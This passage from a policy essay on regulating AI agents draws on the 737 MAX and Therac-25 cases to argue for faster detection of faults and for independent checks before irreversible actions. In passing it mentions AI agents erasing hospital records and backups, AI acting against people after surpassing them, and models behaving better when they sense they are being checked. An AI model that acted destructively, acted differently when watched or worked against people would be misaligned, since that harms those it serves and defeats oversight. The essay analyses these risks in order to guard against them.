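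Their essay is about misuse, in which a person uses AI to do harm. Some of its remedies would help against malfunctioning agents too, since a well-defended hospital is harder for both people and agents to break into. But they object to restricting AI companies because toolmakers shouldn't bear the burden of what criminals do with the tools, and that objection is much weaker when the company's own agent did the damage and no criminal was involved. By their three criteria, grounding the MAX was an ordinary intervention, because it followed actual deaths, applied to the product responsible and used a power the FAA already had. Suspending a faulty AI agent after a break-in could be just as ordinary if a legislature first gave a regulator the power to do it.

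Approving a plane before it carries passengers is different, because it restricts a company before anyone has been hurt, but most people still regard it as normal. The first of the three criteria therefore can't settle whether governments should check powerful AI agents before release, and Kapoor and Narayanan leave room for precaution when the case for it is strong enough. Their practical objection, that a license does little about a model anyone can download, is better. Hospitals and power companies therefore need their own protection whatever governments decide about licenses.

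### Failures that leave no time for a second version

Learning from accidents works only if people survive the first ones and have time to respond. The number of failures a fault causes depends on how often it occurs and how long it takes someone to stop it. Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a day and a fault makes one in 10 million harmful, or ten a day. OpenAI's test agents were online for 54 days before OpenAI began to stop the runs. Over that period, the fault would cause 540 harmful actions. If the company in this example noticed the fault within an hour, there would probably be one harmful action or none. Since the company can switch off its own agents in minutes, it would gain more from faster detection than from faster repair.

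Repairing a bug quickly doesn't help if a single failure can do damage that nobody can undo. The AI Futures Project worries about AI that becomes far more capable than people and acts against them, in which case no regulator would be able to order a redesign. A more ordinary example is an agent that can erase a hospital network's records along with every backup. Boeing could redesign the 737 MAX after its deadly crashes because the company, the FAA and the rest of the fleet were still intact.

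Optimists can reply that big failures usually follow smaller ones. The MAX that crashed in Indonesia had nearly crashed the day before, and the Therac-20 had long been blowing fuses. The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern because they were alarming but did limited damage. But a near miss is useful only if someone recognizes it and has the power to act on it, and the people who saw these did not. Small failures are also less certain to come first with a model that behaves better when there are signs that someone is checking.

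Where a first failure would be unbearable, people have sometimes limited the software's authority in advance. Before any accidental nuclear war had occurred, the superpowers recognized that a warning computer shouldn't launch missiles. AI agents could likewise be required to pass an independent check before any action that is both irreversible and large, though this would slow them somewhat. Ordinary policymaking could produce such a rule, but regulators would have to act sooner than the FDA, which declared the Therac-25 defective after five overdoses, or the FAA, which grounded the MAX after two crashes.
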